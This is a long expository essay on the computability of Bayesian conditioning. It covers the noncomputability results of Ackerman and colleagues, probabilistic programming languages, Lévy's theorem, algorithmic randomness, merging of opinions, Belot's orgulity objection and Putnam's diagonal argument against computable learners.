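No program can condition every joint distribution, even if we consider only those with continuous conditional distributions. This is because a finite amount of information about a joint distribution does not constrain the conditional distribution given one exact reading.

Suppose a conditioning program receives a description of the joint distribution of X and Y, and a computable reading x. The description is a program that lists facts, such as "this region of the square has probability above 0.2", that together determine the distribution. The conditioning program outputs facts about Y given X = x, such as "Y exceeds 1/2 with probability above 0.3". It has no time limit and may output nothing, but every fact it outputs must be true. Ackerman and colleagues assume that the program is correct at least for distributions concentrated on finitely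 many points. They prove that for any such program, any computable joint distribution and any computable reading, some description of that distribution leads the program to never output an informative fact.

The proof works as follows when X and Y are independent and uniform and the reading is 1/2. We write a description D that lists true facts about their joint distribution while running the conditioning program on D itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

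Suppose the conditioning program outputs "given X = 1/2, Y exceeds 1/2 with probability above 0.3". D has listed only finitely many facts by then, and some nearby distribution satisfies them all while giving a tiny positive probability to the point X = 1/2, Y = 0 and none to any other point with X = 1/2. The proof uses a distribution on finitely many points to stay within the assumption. D switches to describing this new distribution. Given X = 1/2, Y is now certain to be 0, so the program's output is false. Since the program never outputs a falsehood, it must never output an informative fact about D. D therefore never switches, and it describes independent uniform variables.

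Anyone who knows that X and Y are independent can condition on X without any work, and a programmer would write D only on purpose. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all distributions, but each distribution might still have its own.

### Hiding halting times in the digits of X

In their central theorem, Ackerman and colleagues close that gap with a single computable joint distribution that no program can condition. We number all programs from 0 and run each on a fixed input. We generate a pair (N, X), where N is a program's number and X is a real number between 0 and 1, as follows.

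1. Choose N at random, giving n the probability (4/5)/5ⁿ. Program 0 has probability 4/5, program 1 has 4/25, and so on.
2. Toss a fair coin for each binary digit of X, and run program N for one step per digit.
3. If program N halts at step k, toss a biased coin for digit k instead. It gives 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.
4. Go back to the fair coin for all later digits.

A program can sample this pair without finding out whether program N eventually halts, because it needs only k steps of program N to produce k digits of X. It can also compute the exact probability that N = n and X begins with a given string of k digits, by running program n for k steps and checking whether one of the k tosses was biased.

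Suppose the agent learns X exactly and updates its credences about N. If program n never halts, X is uniform given N = n, with density 1. If program n halts at step k, the density is 4/3 where digit k is 0 and 2/3 where digit k is 1. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each n by the corresponding density at the observed value of X, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

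For example, suppose program 0 never halts and program 1 halts at step 3. The prior odds of N = 1 against N = 0 are 1 to 5. If the third digit of X is 0, the odds become 4 to 15, and if it is 1, they become 2 to 15. No other digit affects them.

Computing these posteriors would let us solve the halting problem. Let m be a program that clearly runs forever. The posterior odds of n against m, divided by the prior odds, equal 1 if program n never halts and either 4/3 or 2/3 if it does. Approximating this ratio to within 1/9 is enough to decide whether n halts.

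No program can compute the posterior for almost every reading, even with the digits of X as input. The digits don't help because X is random. If such a program existed, we could run it on all possible strings of digits in parallel and wait until strings with more than half of the total probability gave the same answer about whether program n halts. That answer would be correct, so we would have decided the halting problem without any reading, which is impossible.

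The actual proof shows that even the probability of one particular value of N, such as N = 0, encodes whether each program halts. The denominator in Bayes' rule is 4/15 times the sum a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + …, where aₙ is 3 if program n never halts, and otherwise 4 or 2 depending on the digit. A number has at most one base-5 expansion that uses only the digits 2, 3 and 4, so the denominator determines every aₙ. Ackerman and colleagues use this to show that no program computes such a probability on any set of readings with total probability above 5/6. Unlike in the example of the coin that chooses a rational or a random real, no program can make the average error here as small as we like.

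The conditional distribution is still continuous except at fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so the earlier kind of discontinuity isn't the cause. An agent that has read only the first k digits can condition on them like any other finite record. If program 7 halts at step one billion, that doesn't affect the agent's credences until it reads the billionth digit.

### Smoother densities

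The density of X in this construction jumps between 4/3 and 2/3, but removing the jumps does not make the conditional distribution of N computable. In a second construction by Ackerman and colleagues, the density given N = n still equals 4/3 or 2/3 on three quarters of the unit interval if program n halts, but it moves between those values along infinitely differentiable curves. The conditional distribution of N is then continuous at every reading, but no program can compute it on any set of readings whose probability exceeds 11/12.

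*Conditional measure and the violation of Van Lambalgen's theorem for Martin-Löf randomness* (Bauwens, 2015) gives a simpler construction based on the same idea. It assigns two numbers, 2n and 2n + 1, to each program n. If program n never halts, both numbers have a flat density of relative height 1. If it halts at time t, each density is a wave that repeats at intervals of 2⁻ᵗ, with the second wave shifted by a quarter of a period. Each wave has an average height of 1, but at every reading at least one of them has height 0 or 2. One can therefore tell from the conditional distribution at any reading whether program n halts, even though the distribution is continuous everywhere.

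Smoothness doesn't help because smooth curves can be arbitrarily steep. If a program halts at step k, the density changes over distances of about 2⁻ᵏ, so an agent needs roughly k binary digits of the reading to know the density's height there. Because the density is continuous, some finite number of digits is enough for any desired accuracy, but to compute that number the agent would need a bound on how late programs can halt, which no program can compute.

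Ackerman and colleagues prove that when a unique continuous conditional distribution exists, finding it is exactly as hard as finding the limit of a convergent sequence whose rate of convergence is unknown. The conditional distribution is therefore limit-computable in this case.

### When a program can condition

Statisticians successfully condition on data every day, and the theorems must be consistent with this. Ackerman and colleagues identify several broad cases in which conditioning is computable.

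The easiest case is discrete data, where each possible observation has positive probability and a program can tell the possible observations apart. The program samples X and Y together, discards the pair if X differs from the observed value x, and repeats until they match. The Y it keeps has exactly the conditional distribution of Y given X = x. On average this takes 1/P(X = x) attempts, which is about a million for a particular record of twenty fair coin tosses. Roy told Muehlhauser in *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI* that the best practical systems work nothing like this. The list of rationals doesn't count as discrete data, even though each rational has positive probability, because a program that reads digits can never be sure which rational it is reading.

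For continuous data, the usual method is Bayes' rule with densities. If p(x|y) is the density of the reading x given Y = y, the posterior probability that Y lies in a set B is

∫_B p(x|y) P_Y(dy) / ∫ p(x|y) P_Y(dy)

where the lower integral runs over all values of y. A program can compute the posterior if p is positive and bounded and a single program computes p(x|y) from x and y. The pair (N, X) fails the last condition. For each fixed n, the density of X is trivial to compute, but no one program computes it for every n, because that program would have to know which programs halt.

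Some useful models have no such density. *Posterior distributions are computable from predictive distributions* (Freer and Roy, 2010) studies exchangeable sequences, whose probabilities stay the same when we reorder the observations. By de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence behaves like independent draws from an unknown distribution. The paper shows how to turn an algorithm that samples the sequence into one that computes the posterior for the unknown distribution, given the observations. This method covers many models in which the unknown object is an entire distribution instead of a few parameters.

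In the remaining case, the agent reads a noisy measurement U + E, where U is the quantity of interest and E is an independent error with a bounded, computable density p_E. The density of the reading x given U = u is p_E(x − u), which a program can compute however complicated the distribution of U is. Conditioning on the noisy reading is therefore computable, even when conditioning on U itself is not. The agent can also compute its credences about any other computable quantity V from the reading, as long as E is independent of the pair (U, V).

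### The rational-or-real example with noise

In the earlier example, a coin flip determines whether the number is a listed rational or a uniform draw. Suppose 1/2 is first on the list and the instrument adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. The agent reads 0.5.

If X is exactly 1/2, the density of this reading is the peak of the Gaussian curve, 1/(0.01√(2π)), or about 39.9. The hypothesis X = 1/2 has prior probability 1/4, so it contributes about 9.97. A uniform X gives the reading a density of about 1 and has prior probability 1/2, so it contributes about 0.5. The other rationals can only add to the total for "rational", so the posterior probability of "rational" is at least 9.97/10.47, or about 0.95. It can't exceed about 0.98, because the other rationals have a combined prior probability of only 1/4.

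The posterior now varies continuously with the reading. Suppose the rationals are listed in order of denominator. The posterior of "rational" is then about 0.47 at a reading of 0.525 (21/40) and about 0.002 at 1/√2 (about 0.707). Exact conditioning would give 1 at the first reading and 0 at the second.

Noise has a similar effect on the pair (N, X). When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the digits of X from about the tenth onward barely affect the reading. A program that halts at step 100 then produces practically the same readings as one that never halts, so the agent can compute an accurate posterior without knowing whether the program halts.

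As the noise shrinks, these posteriors approach the exact one, but Ackerman and colleagues point out that this doesn't give us a way to compute it. A program can condition at each fixed level of noise, but no program can compute how small the noise must be for the answer to be within, say, 0.01 of the exact one. If one could, we could use it to compute the exact posterior to any accuracy.

### Probabilistic programming languages

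These results apply most directly to probabilistic programming languages. A user writes a program that generates random data, then supplies some observations, and the system is supposed to work out what they imply about the program's hidden variables. Ackerman and colleagues have shown that the most expressive of these languages cannot offer a conditioning operation that always works, because they can describe every computable distribution.

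The main languages, including Stan, Pyro, Gen and PyMC, handle continuous observations by giving each run of the program a weight that depends on the observation's probability or density in that run. Saad shows that this can fail even when the right answer is obvious. Let X have a standard normal distribution, and suppose we observe that X² = 4. By symmetry, X is 2 or −2 with probability 1/2 each. Some systems sample values of X at random, none of which has a square of exactly 4, so every run gets a weight of zero. Others require the user to add artificial noise to the observation, and Saad objects that this changes the model.

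Another of Saad's examples resembles the coin flip between a rational and a real. A fair coin flip determines whether Z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 or is the result of a second fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. We observe that Z is exactly 1. This observation has probability zero under the uniform distribution and 1/2 under the second coin flip, so Z came from the second coin with probability 1. A system that compares the uniform distribution's density, which is 1, directly with the coin's probability of 1/2 gives the second coin a posterior of only 1/3.

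Saad instead returns to Kolmogorov's approach, in which the user specifies the whole quantity that the observation measures, such as X², and obtains a conditional distribution for almost every possible value of that quantity at once. Saad derives an explicit version of Bayes' rule for a wide class of programs with loops, branches, and mixtures of discrete and continuous variables. This rule is compatible with the noncomputability theorems because its formula can contain quantities, such as the density of X given N, that no program computes in general.

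Other designers restrict what counts as an observation. SLICE, the language in *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026), can condition on an exact value that has positive probability, but it generally can't condition on the exact value of a continuous sample unless the user widens that value to a small interval.

Di Gianantonio and Edalat (2025), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming*, build a similar restriction into the definition of an event. They represent an event by two disjoint open sets: O, which confirms the event, and O′, which refutes it. They define the conditional probability of U as

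P(U and O) / (1 − P(O′))

As a program learns more about the event, O and O′ can only grow, so this value can only rise, and the program can approximate it from below. If O and O′ together have probability 1, the formula reduces to the usual ratio. An exact reading of a continuous quantity gives the program no usable information, because a single point contains no nonempty open set and O is therefore empty. A program that drew samples until one matched the reading would keep rejecting them forever.

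### Does noise solve the problem?

Roy told Muehlhauser that in a world subject to noise, "it seems that many theoretical obstructions melt away". He cites work by Braverman, Grigo and Rojas on dynamical systems, whose long-run statistical behaviour can be uncomputable but becomes computable when a little noise disturbs the motion. Real instruments are noisy, so on this view the uncomputable examples do not describe real measurements.

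If an instrument adds errors with a known distribution, a model that includes them is more accurate. But if a user adds noise to get a program to run, the choice of noise can affect the answer. In the unit square, a small error in X − Y and a small error in X/Y lead to different conclusions about X, even in the limit as the errors shrink to zero. The condition "X = Y" doesn't specify which error to use, so the user may choose between these conclusions without meaning to.

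Under the noise theorem, the agent still conditions on the exact value of U + E, which has infinitely many digits and probability zero. But the noise gives nearby readings nearly the same posterior, and a program can work out how near they need to be. A few digits are therefore enough for an approximate answer with a known error.

An actual display shows only a few digits. If an instrument without noise rounds X to 0.50, the agent learns that X lies between about 0.495 and 0.505. In the rational-or-real example, the number 1/2 alone contributes probability 0.25 and the uniform draw contributes 0.005, so the posterior of "rational" is at least 0.98. A program can compute this posterior as accurately as we like by checking which rationals on the list fall in the interval. Finite precision therefore makes the agent's update on the displayed value computable, with or without noise.

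This suggests that an exact reading is a reasonable idealization of a long finite one when a program can bound the difference. Independent noise with a known density provides such a bound, and so do many ordinary statistical models. For the pair (N, X), longer readings also bring the agent's posterior closer to the exact one, but the agent cannot compute how many digits it needs.

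## Whether finite updates converge to the infinite one

The convergence in the (N, X) example is one case of Lévy's upward theorem, a general result that Paul Lévy proved in 1937. Suppose an agent wants to estimate a quantity that depends on an infinite data stream. After each observation, its estimate is the average of the quantity over all streams that fit the observations so far, weighted by its prior. The theorem guarantees that, with prior probability one, these estimates converge to the estimate the agent would have if it conditioned on the whole stream. It requires only that the quantity have a finite average size.

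If the stream determines the quantity, the limit is its true value. An event can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, so the agent's credence in an event that the stream determines converges to 1 or 0 accordingly.

This theorem is the main reason to treat infinitary updating as the limit of finitary updating, and it holds even when no program can compute the limit, as in the rational-or-real example.

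An agent's beliefs can fail to converge to the truth on streams with probability zero. An agent that expects fair coin tosses is certain that a one will eventually appear. If the stream is all zeros, the agent stays certain of this no matter how many zeros it sees.

### Why the estimates converge

Suppose we divide a sequence of fair coin tosses into blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let V be the event that some block is all heads. Block k is all heads with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so if none of the first ten blocks (55 tosses) is all heads, the agent's credence in V is below 1/1024. Ten heads at the start of the eleventh block would bring the credence back above one half.

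Such recoveries are rare. Let q be the probability that V has not happened by toss 55 but the agent's credence in it later reaches 1/32. Once the credence reaches 1/32, V happens with probability at least 1/32, so the probability that V happens after toss 55 is at least q/32. That probability is also below 1/1024, so q is below 1/32. Before the first toss, the agent can therefore be more than 96% sure that its credence in V will stay within 1/32 of the truth from toss 55 on.

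Similar reasoning proves Lévy's theorem for events in general. Any event has an approximation that finite records settle, with only a tiny probability that the two differ. Once the agent has settled the approximation, its credence in the original event can be badly wrong only if the two actually differ or the agent comes to think it fairly likely that they do, and both are improbable.

### The streams on which estimates converge

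The theory of algorithmic randomness can identify the streams on which the estimates converge, which Lévy's theorem does not do. A stream is algorithmically random relative to a prior if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind that a program can carry out. We can't require a random stream to have every property of probability one, because under a fair coin no stream does. For any stream x, the property of being different from x has probability one, but x lacks it.

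Per Martin-Löf defined a test as a list of confirmable events U₁, U₂, ... that a program can generate, where Uₙ has prior probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A stream fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ. Under a fair coin, for example, the all-zeros stream fails the test in which Uₙ is "the first n bits are zeros". Every other stream that a program can print fails a similar test. There are only countably many tests, and a stream fails each with probability zero, so with probability one it passes them all, which makes it Martin-Löf random. Claus-Peter Schnorr also required that a program can compute the probability of each Uₙ. This leaves fewer tests, so more streams are Schnorr random than Martin-Löf random.

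Whether a stream is random depends on the agent's prior. The all-ones stream is not random for an agent that expects fair coin tosses, but it is random for one that gives the all-ones hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2, because every event containing the stream then has probability at least 1/2.

In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando connect these definitions to Lévy's theorem. They consider nonnegative quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose average it can compute. If the prior is computable and gives every finite record positive probability, the Schnorr random streams are exactly those on which the agent's estimates of all these quantities converge to the truth.

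If a program can't compute the average, even Martin-Löf randomness is not enough to guarantee convergence. Some Martin-Löf random streams, read as binary fractions, have a value Ω that a program can approximate from below. An agent that expects fair coin tosses can assign a credence to the event that its data stream, read the same way, is less than Ω. This event is confirmable, and it is false if the stream is Ω. After the agent sees n bits of Ω, its credence in the event is the binary fraction formed by the remaining digits of Ω, which is at least 1/2 whenever the next digit is a one. That happens infinitely often, so the credence does not converge to 0.

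A Martin-Löf random stream is called density random if credences in all confirmable events converge to the truth on it. Huttegger and colleagues prove that these are exactly the streams on which the estimates converge for every quantity that a program can approximate from below, provided that the quantity raised to a fixed power greater than one, such as its square, has a finite average.

### When a computable rate exists

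An agent that knows only that its estimates converge can't tell how close its current estimate is to the truth. It also needs a rate of convergence, which gives, for any margin of error, a stage after which the estimates stay within that margin.

The argument about V gives something close to a rate of convergence for any confirmable event whose probability is computable. For each k, a program lists records that confirm the event until the probability that the event happens without any of them is below 4⁻ᵏ. Let nₖ be the length of the longest record listed. With probability above 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, the agent's credence stays within 2⁻ᵏ of the truth from stage nₖ on. This bound can fail, but the probabilities of failure have a finite sum, so on almost every stream it fails for only finitely many k. The remaining values of k give a computable rate. The agent can't be certain where the bound will fail,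 but it can be 99.9% sure that it holds for every k above 10.

Huttegger and colleagues prove that a program with access to a whole Schnorr random stream can compute a rate of convergence for their first class of quantities. If every function computable from the stream eventually stays below some computable function, a program can compute a rate without the stream. Fair coin tosses produce such a stream with probability zero, and the paper leaves open whether other streams have computable rates. For confirmable events with computable probabilities, the guarantees above give a computable rate on every Martin-Löf random stream, because any stream on which infinitely many of them fail also fails a Martin-Löf test.

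An agent's estimates of a quantity whose average is not computable can converge without any computable rate. Huttegger and colleagues show this with a construction based on the halting problem. A simpler example uses repeated tosses of a fair coin. If program i halts after t steps, it adds 4⁻ⁱ to the quantity when toss t is heads and nothing when it is tails. Before toss t, program i contributes half of 4⁻ⁱ to the agent's estimate, and the toss raises or lowers the estimate by that amount.

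Suppose that after n tosses, i is the lowest-numbered program that has not halted yet but eventually will. The agent's estimate is then wrong by at least 4⁻ⁱ/3, even if the tosses for all the other programs partly offset the error. So once a convergence rate guarantees an error below 4⁻ⁱ/3, any program numbered i or lower that has not yet halted never will. A computable rate on even one stream would therefore solve the halting problem. The agent can't compute its estimates either, since the first one already encodes which programs halt.

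### Whether two agents come to agree

Two agents with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same data, so it matters whether they eventually agree as they see more of it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about this in 1962. Suppose agent Q's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to agent P's, which means that Q gives probability zero to every event that P gives probability zero. Then Q is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their posteriors for any event, including events about the infinite future, will shrink to zero.

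The condition is not symmetric. Let Q be the distribution for fair coin tosses, and let P be the coin prior, split evenly between fair coin tosses and the all-ones hypothesis. Under Q, a zero appears with probability 1, and once it does, P and Q assign the same probabilities to all later tosses. But P gives probability 1/2 to an endless stream of ones, on which the two never agree, because P's probability for another one approaches 1 while Q's stays at 1/2. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is sufficient for merging and essentially necessary.

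Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a weaker kind of merging, in which the agents only have to agree about the next observation. They used results about merging to show that rational players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, if their actual play is absolutely continuous with respect to their beliefs.

Agents can merge in this weak sense and still disagree completely about the infinite future. Suppose one agent expects fair coin tosses, and another thinks the bits are independent and bit n is a one with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√n). By bit 100 their predictions differ by only 0.025, and the difference keeps shrinking. But the squared differences have an infinite sum, so some event about the whole stream has probability 0 for one agent and 1 for the other, and no finite record changes either probability. If the second agent's probability is 1/2 + 1/(4n)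 instead, the sum is finite and the agents' probabilities merge for every event about the stream.

Algorithmic randomness gives another way to describe this difference. In the first case no stream is random for both agents, and in the second the same streams are random for both. This follows from a 1987 theorem by Vovk about pairs of computable priors. According to Zaffora Blando, two computable agents who agree on which streams are random can be seen as expecting the same global regularities in the data, and this agreement is enough for their opinions to merge with probability one.

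Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, define randomness through merging. They measure the gap between two agents' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the first agent's expectation of the logarithm of its probability for the next bit divided by the second agent's. The second agent is close enough if the first agent's expectation of the total divergence over the whole stream is finite. For a computable agent whose prior gives every finite record positive probability, a stream is Martin-Löf random exactly when the total divergence along it is finite for every computable agent that is close enough. If the expected total must also be computable, the theorem characterizes Schnorr randomness instead.

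If P gives probability 1/2 to Q's prior being correct, then Q expects the total divergence between their predictions to be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. A standard inequality then implies that Q expects fewer than 35 of their predictions to differ by more than 0.1. The bound does not limit how late these disagreements may come.

### Whose probability one?

Lévy's theorem guarantees that the finite updates converge to the infinite one with probability one according to the agent's own prior. Brian Skyrms, whom Zaffora Blando quotes in *Pride and Probability*, thinks it makes no sense for the agent to worry about the exceptions, because "The measure in question is your degree of belief." An agent with a coherent prior already believes that it will not encounter them. So a coherent agent can't be sceptical about its own learning, though the theorem doesn't assure an outside observer that the agent's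 updates will converge.

Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this certainty is a defect. Suppose an agent wants to know whether its data stream eventually becomes all zeros. Its computable prior gives probability 1/2 to fair coin tosses forever and 1/2 to a process that produces k fair coin tosses and then only zeros, where k is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on.

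If the tenth bit is a one and eleven zeros follow, the agent's credence that the stream eventually becomes all zeros is above 1/2. If the next bit is a one, the credence drops to about one in four million. A long enough run of zeros then raises it above 1/2 again. If the stream repeats this pattern forever, the credence keeps rising and falling and never converges. The agent gives such streams probability zero, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing infinitely many runs of zeros that are each longer than all the bits before it.

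The streams on which the agent fails are nevertheless common in a topological sense. In one game, two players build a stream by taking turns adding finite blocks of bits. A set of streams is meagre, or topologically small, if the second player can keep the stream out of it whatever the first player does. The set of streams on which the agent succeeds is meagre, because the second player can add a long run of zeros and then a one on every turn. Belot proves the same for every prior under which, after any record, further bits could still push the probability on such a question both above and below 1/2.

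Belot acknowledges that other methods open to both answers also fail on typical streams. He objects that a Bayesian agent must assign probability zero to its own failure, even when it knows how many streams would make it fail.

### Replies to Belot

Huttegger and colleagues reply to such objections by appealing to algorithmic randomness. For the classes of quantities they study, a computable agent fails on exactly the streams that are not random relative to its prior, so its assignment of probability zero to failure is not arbitrary. The stream that keeps changing the agent's mind, for example, fails a Martin-Löf test. This explains why the agent expects to succeed, but it gives no independent reason to think that the data will be random relative to that prior. Belot also denies that the failures are merely sceptical scenarios, since in his setting observation eventually refutes every false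 hypothesis about which stream is the true one.

The objection applies to a limited range of questions. Zaffora Blando considers priors that give every finite record positive probability. If finite records determine a quantity to any accuracy, the agent's estimates of it converge on every stream. If finite records can confirm an event, or can refute it, the estimates converge on a topologically typical set of streams. Failure can be typical only for more complex events. One is that the stream eventually becomes all zeros, which finite records can neither confirm nor refute. Another is that the stream is Martin-Löf random relative to the agent's own computable prior. The agent is certain of this event whatever it sees, but the random streams form a meagre set.

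One can also doubt that topological size should guide belief. The streams in which the proportion of ones tends to 1/2 form a meagre set, so someone who expected topologically typical data would expect a fair coin to violate the law of large numbers. Huttegger argues, in a passage that Zaffora Blando quotes, that no general principle should connect topology and probability in the way Belot needs, because topology is about closeness and probability is about rational belief. Huttegger's *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) nevertheless accepts that some hypotheses may remain beyond the reach of any finite investigation, and proposes a nonstandard theory of probability to represent this.

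Adam Elga suggests giving up countable additivity, as does *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. The agent then need not be certain that it will learn the truth. Lopez-Wild's theorem would rule this out for computable agents, but the theorem depends on how a program receives descriptions of events. Suppose an agent treats the bits as fair coin tosses and, after every finite record, gives probability 1/2 to the stream eventually becoming all zeros. These credences are finitely additive, and a program can easily compute them for every event built from finite records and this hypothesis. The agent avoids overconfidence, but it is certain that it will never learn whether the stream becomes all zeros.

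## What a computable agent gives up by conditioning

Suppose an agent knows that some program generates its data stream, but not which one. If the agent has a computable prior that gives every finite record positive probability, it can condition on every new bit. But conditioning might still be a poor way for a program to learn.

An agent without computational limits loses nothing by conditioning. Its prior can give every computable stream positive probability, and its probability for the correct next bit then tends to 1 on each of them. Juhl (1993), in *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry*, proves that for a general type of inductive problem, if a problem is solvable, conditioning from some prior solves it, but that this is not true for computationally bounded agents.

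### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable prior can learn every computable stream. Given any computable prior, a program can build a computable stream that the prior never learns. At each step, the program approximates the prior's probability that the next bit is a one, to within 0.1. If the approximation is above 1/2, the program adds a zero; otherwise it adds a one. The prior's probability for the correct next bit is therefore never above 0.6, however much of the stream the agent has seen.

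The resulting stream may be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession, which comes from a uniform prior over the bias of a coin, assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being a one after k ones in n bits. The probability of a one starts at 1/2, and the program adds a one. This raises the probability to 2/3, so the program adds a zero, which brings it back to 1/2. If the program computes these fractions exactly, it produces 101010…, and Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Giving the alternating stream a prior probability of 1/2 and Laplace's rule the other half would fix this, but the program would then produce 0110101010…, and the new prior would fail on that stream.

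Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam wanted such a formula to eventually detect any computable pattern, since he thought scientists would. One of his examples was a law under which the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

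Putnam thought a more ordinary scientific method escapes the problem. The scientist accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data, and so eventually accepts the true computable pattern if anyone ever proposes it. But the proposals come from outside the method. No single program can generate all the computable streams, so a source that proposes all of them is uncomputable. Sterkenburg points out, following Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, that a Bayesian with access to the same proposals could spread its prior over them and do just as well. If a program has to generate the proposals, the diagonal argument applies to that program too.

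Putnam's argument therefore reveals a major limitation that comes from being computable, not from conditioning. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) shows that every method of prediction fails far more often than it succeeds, and that no method succeeds everywhere the others do. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents the universal prior as an attempt to avoid Putnam's argument by relaxing the requirement of computability. To find something a computable agent gives up by conditioning, we need a task that some program can do but no program that conditions can.

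### A task for which conditioning is a handicap

Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical Learners Pay a Price for Bayesianism*, construct a problem that a computable learner can solve, but only if it is not Bayesian. The learner sees random symbols from an unknown set that some program can list. After each symbol it names a program, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on one program that lists exactly that set. A Bayesian learner must always name a program for the set with the highest posterior probability. Some uncomputable learner follows this rule and succeeds. A computable learner can also follow the rule, but none that does so succeeds.

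A simplified example, modelled on their construction, shows how this can happen. The learner sees a number n and then an endless series of letters. A fair coin decides whether the letters come from the small set or the large set. Both sets contain A and B, and the large set also contains C if program n halts on input n. If program n never halts on that input, the two sets are the same. If it halts after t steps, C has probability 2⁻ᵗ on each draw from the large set, so a program can generate the letters without first determining whether program n ever halts. A second coin decides the relative frequencies of A and B. On heads, they are equally common. On tails, A is twice as common as B in draws from the small set, and B is twice as common as A in draws from the large set.

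A very simple learning program succeeds at this task. Until a C appears, the learner names a program that lists A and B. After that, it names one that lists all three letters. If C is in the set, it eventually appears with probability 1, so the learner changes its answer at most once and ends up right.

A Bayesian learner has to take the As and Bs into account. Suppose program n halts only after a very long time, so that the sets differ but C is extremely rare. The learner must name the more probable set, which is the small one if it has seen more As than Bs and the large one if it has seen more Bs. When A and B are equally common, the lead changes infinitely often with probability 1. If program n never halts, the two sets are the same and the learner doesn't need to change its answer, but it has no way to find out that they are the same.

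If a computable Bayesian learner always settled on an answer, we could use it to solve the halting problem. For a given n, we search for two records without a C, one with more As and one with more Bs, after which the learner names the same program. If program n never halts, we will find two such records, because the learner settles while the lead keeps switching between As and Bs. Once we have them, we know that program n can't halt very late, because if it did, the learner would have named the less probable set after one of the records. We can calculate a step after which program n can't halt, and run it up to that step to see whether it halts. If we also run program n during the search, the procedure always finishes.

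Roy (2011), in *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming*, details the original construction, in which the two sets differ if a certain program halts on at least two inputs. There too, the computable Bayesian fails because it keeps switching between two correct answers. One might reasonably consider this good enough. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) defines a weaker kind of success at naming programs, in which every guess must be correct from some point on but the guesses can keep changing. The computable Bayesian succeeds by that standard. Roy notes that Osherson and colleagues point out that their result depends on the criterion of success.

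Roy also argues that the posterior for the set, given the whole infinite sequence of symbols, is discontinuous everywhere, which is why Ackerman and colleagues compare the result to their rational-or-real example. In the simplified example, if program n halts, the posterior assigns probability 1 to the large set when C appears and to the small set when it never does. Any finite beginning of a sequence without a C can be continued with a C, so the posterior is discontinuous at sequences without one. But once a C has appeared, later letters can't change the posterior, so it is continuous at sequences that contain one. Roy's argument also covers only sequences without a C, so "everywhere" seems too strong.

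The discontinuity means that no program can compute this posterior from the infinite sequence. The Bayesian does worse than the simple program because it can't determine when its two hypotheses are the same. The discontinuity doesn't explain the difference, since it also applies to the simple program, which handles it by revising its answer once.

### Total and partial predictors

This difficulty doesn't arise in the task Belot studies, which is predicting the next bit of a computable stream. Two programs that generate the same stream make the same predictions, so switching between them does no harm.

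A predictor is a program that reads a finite record and guesses the next bit. It is total if it always gives an answer, and partial if it runs forever on some records. It learns a stream if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, where giving no answer counts as a mistake.

One strategy is learning by enumeration. The learner has a list of streams that a single program can generate, and it predicts using the first stream on the list that fits the data. If the true stream is on the list, the data eventually rule out every false candidate ahead of it, and the learner makes no mistakes from then on. A class of streams is listable if some such list contains all of them. The class of all computable streams is not listable because, for any such list, the stream whose nth bit is the opposite of the nth bit of the nth stream is computable but not on the list.

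Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in 1972 that total predictors can learn exactly the listable classes. Given a total predictor, we can extend each finite record forever using the predictor's guesses. A single program can generate all the resulting streams. They include every stream the predictor learns, because the predictor's guesses on such a stream are all correct from some point on. Conversely, given a list, we can add every stream that ends in endless zeros, so that every finite record fits some stream on the list. Learning by enumeration then gives a total predictor.

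Belot credits Juhl with observing that, when the task is to name a program, Bayesian learning is essentially a kind of learning by enumeration and so has the same limitations. A prior ranks hypotheses by probability, much as an enumeration ranks them by position.

### Self-describing streams

A partial predictor can learn classes that no total predictor can. The standard example, due to Bārzdiņš and to Lenore and Manuel Blum, uses a numbering of all programs. A stream is self-describing if, for some k, it begins with k zeros followed by a one, and program k generates the whole stream.

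One predictor learns all the self-describing streams, and its only mistake on each is failing to predict the first 1. It predicts 0 until a 1 appears, counts the k zeros before it, and then uses program k to predict the rest. The predictor is partial because program k may never give an answer on a stream that isn't self-describing.

Many such streams exist because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own number. If a method turns any number k into a computable stream, then for some k, program k generates the stream that the method assigns to k. For example, some program k generates k zeros, a one and then the binary digits of π. The same holds for any other computable stream in place of π.

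No total predictor learns all the self-describing streams. For any such predictor and any k, there is a stream that starts with k zeros and a 1, and in which each later bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. By the recursion theorem, there is some k for which program k generates this stream. That stream is self-describing, but the predictor is wrong about every bit after the first 1.

Even a partial predictor can't learn every computable stream. If one did, every record would have an extension on which the predictor outputs a bit. A program could search for such an extension, append the opposite bit, and repeat. This would produce a computable stream on which the predictor is wrong infinitely often.

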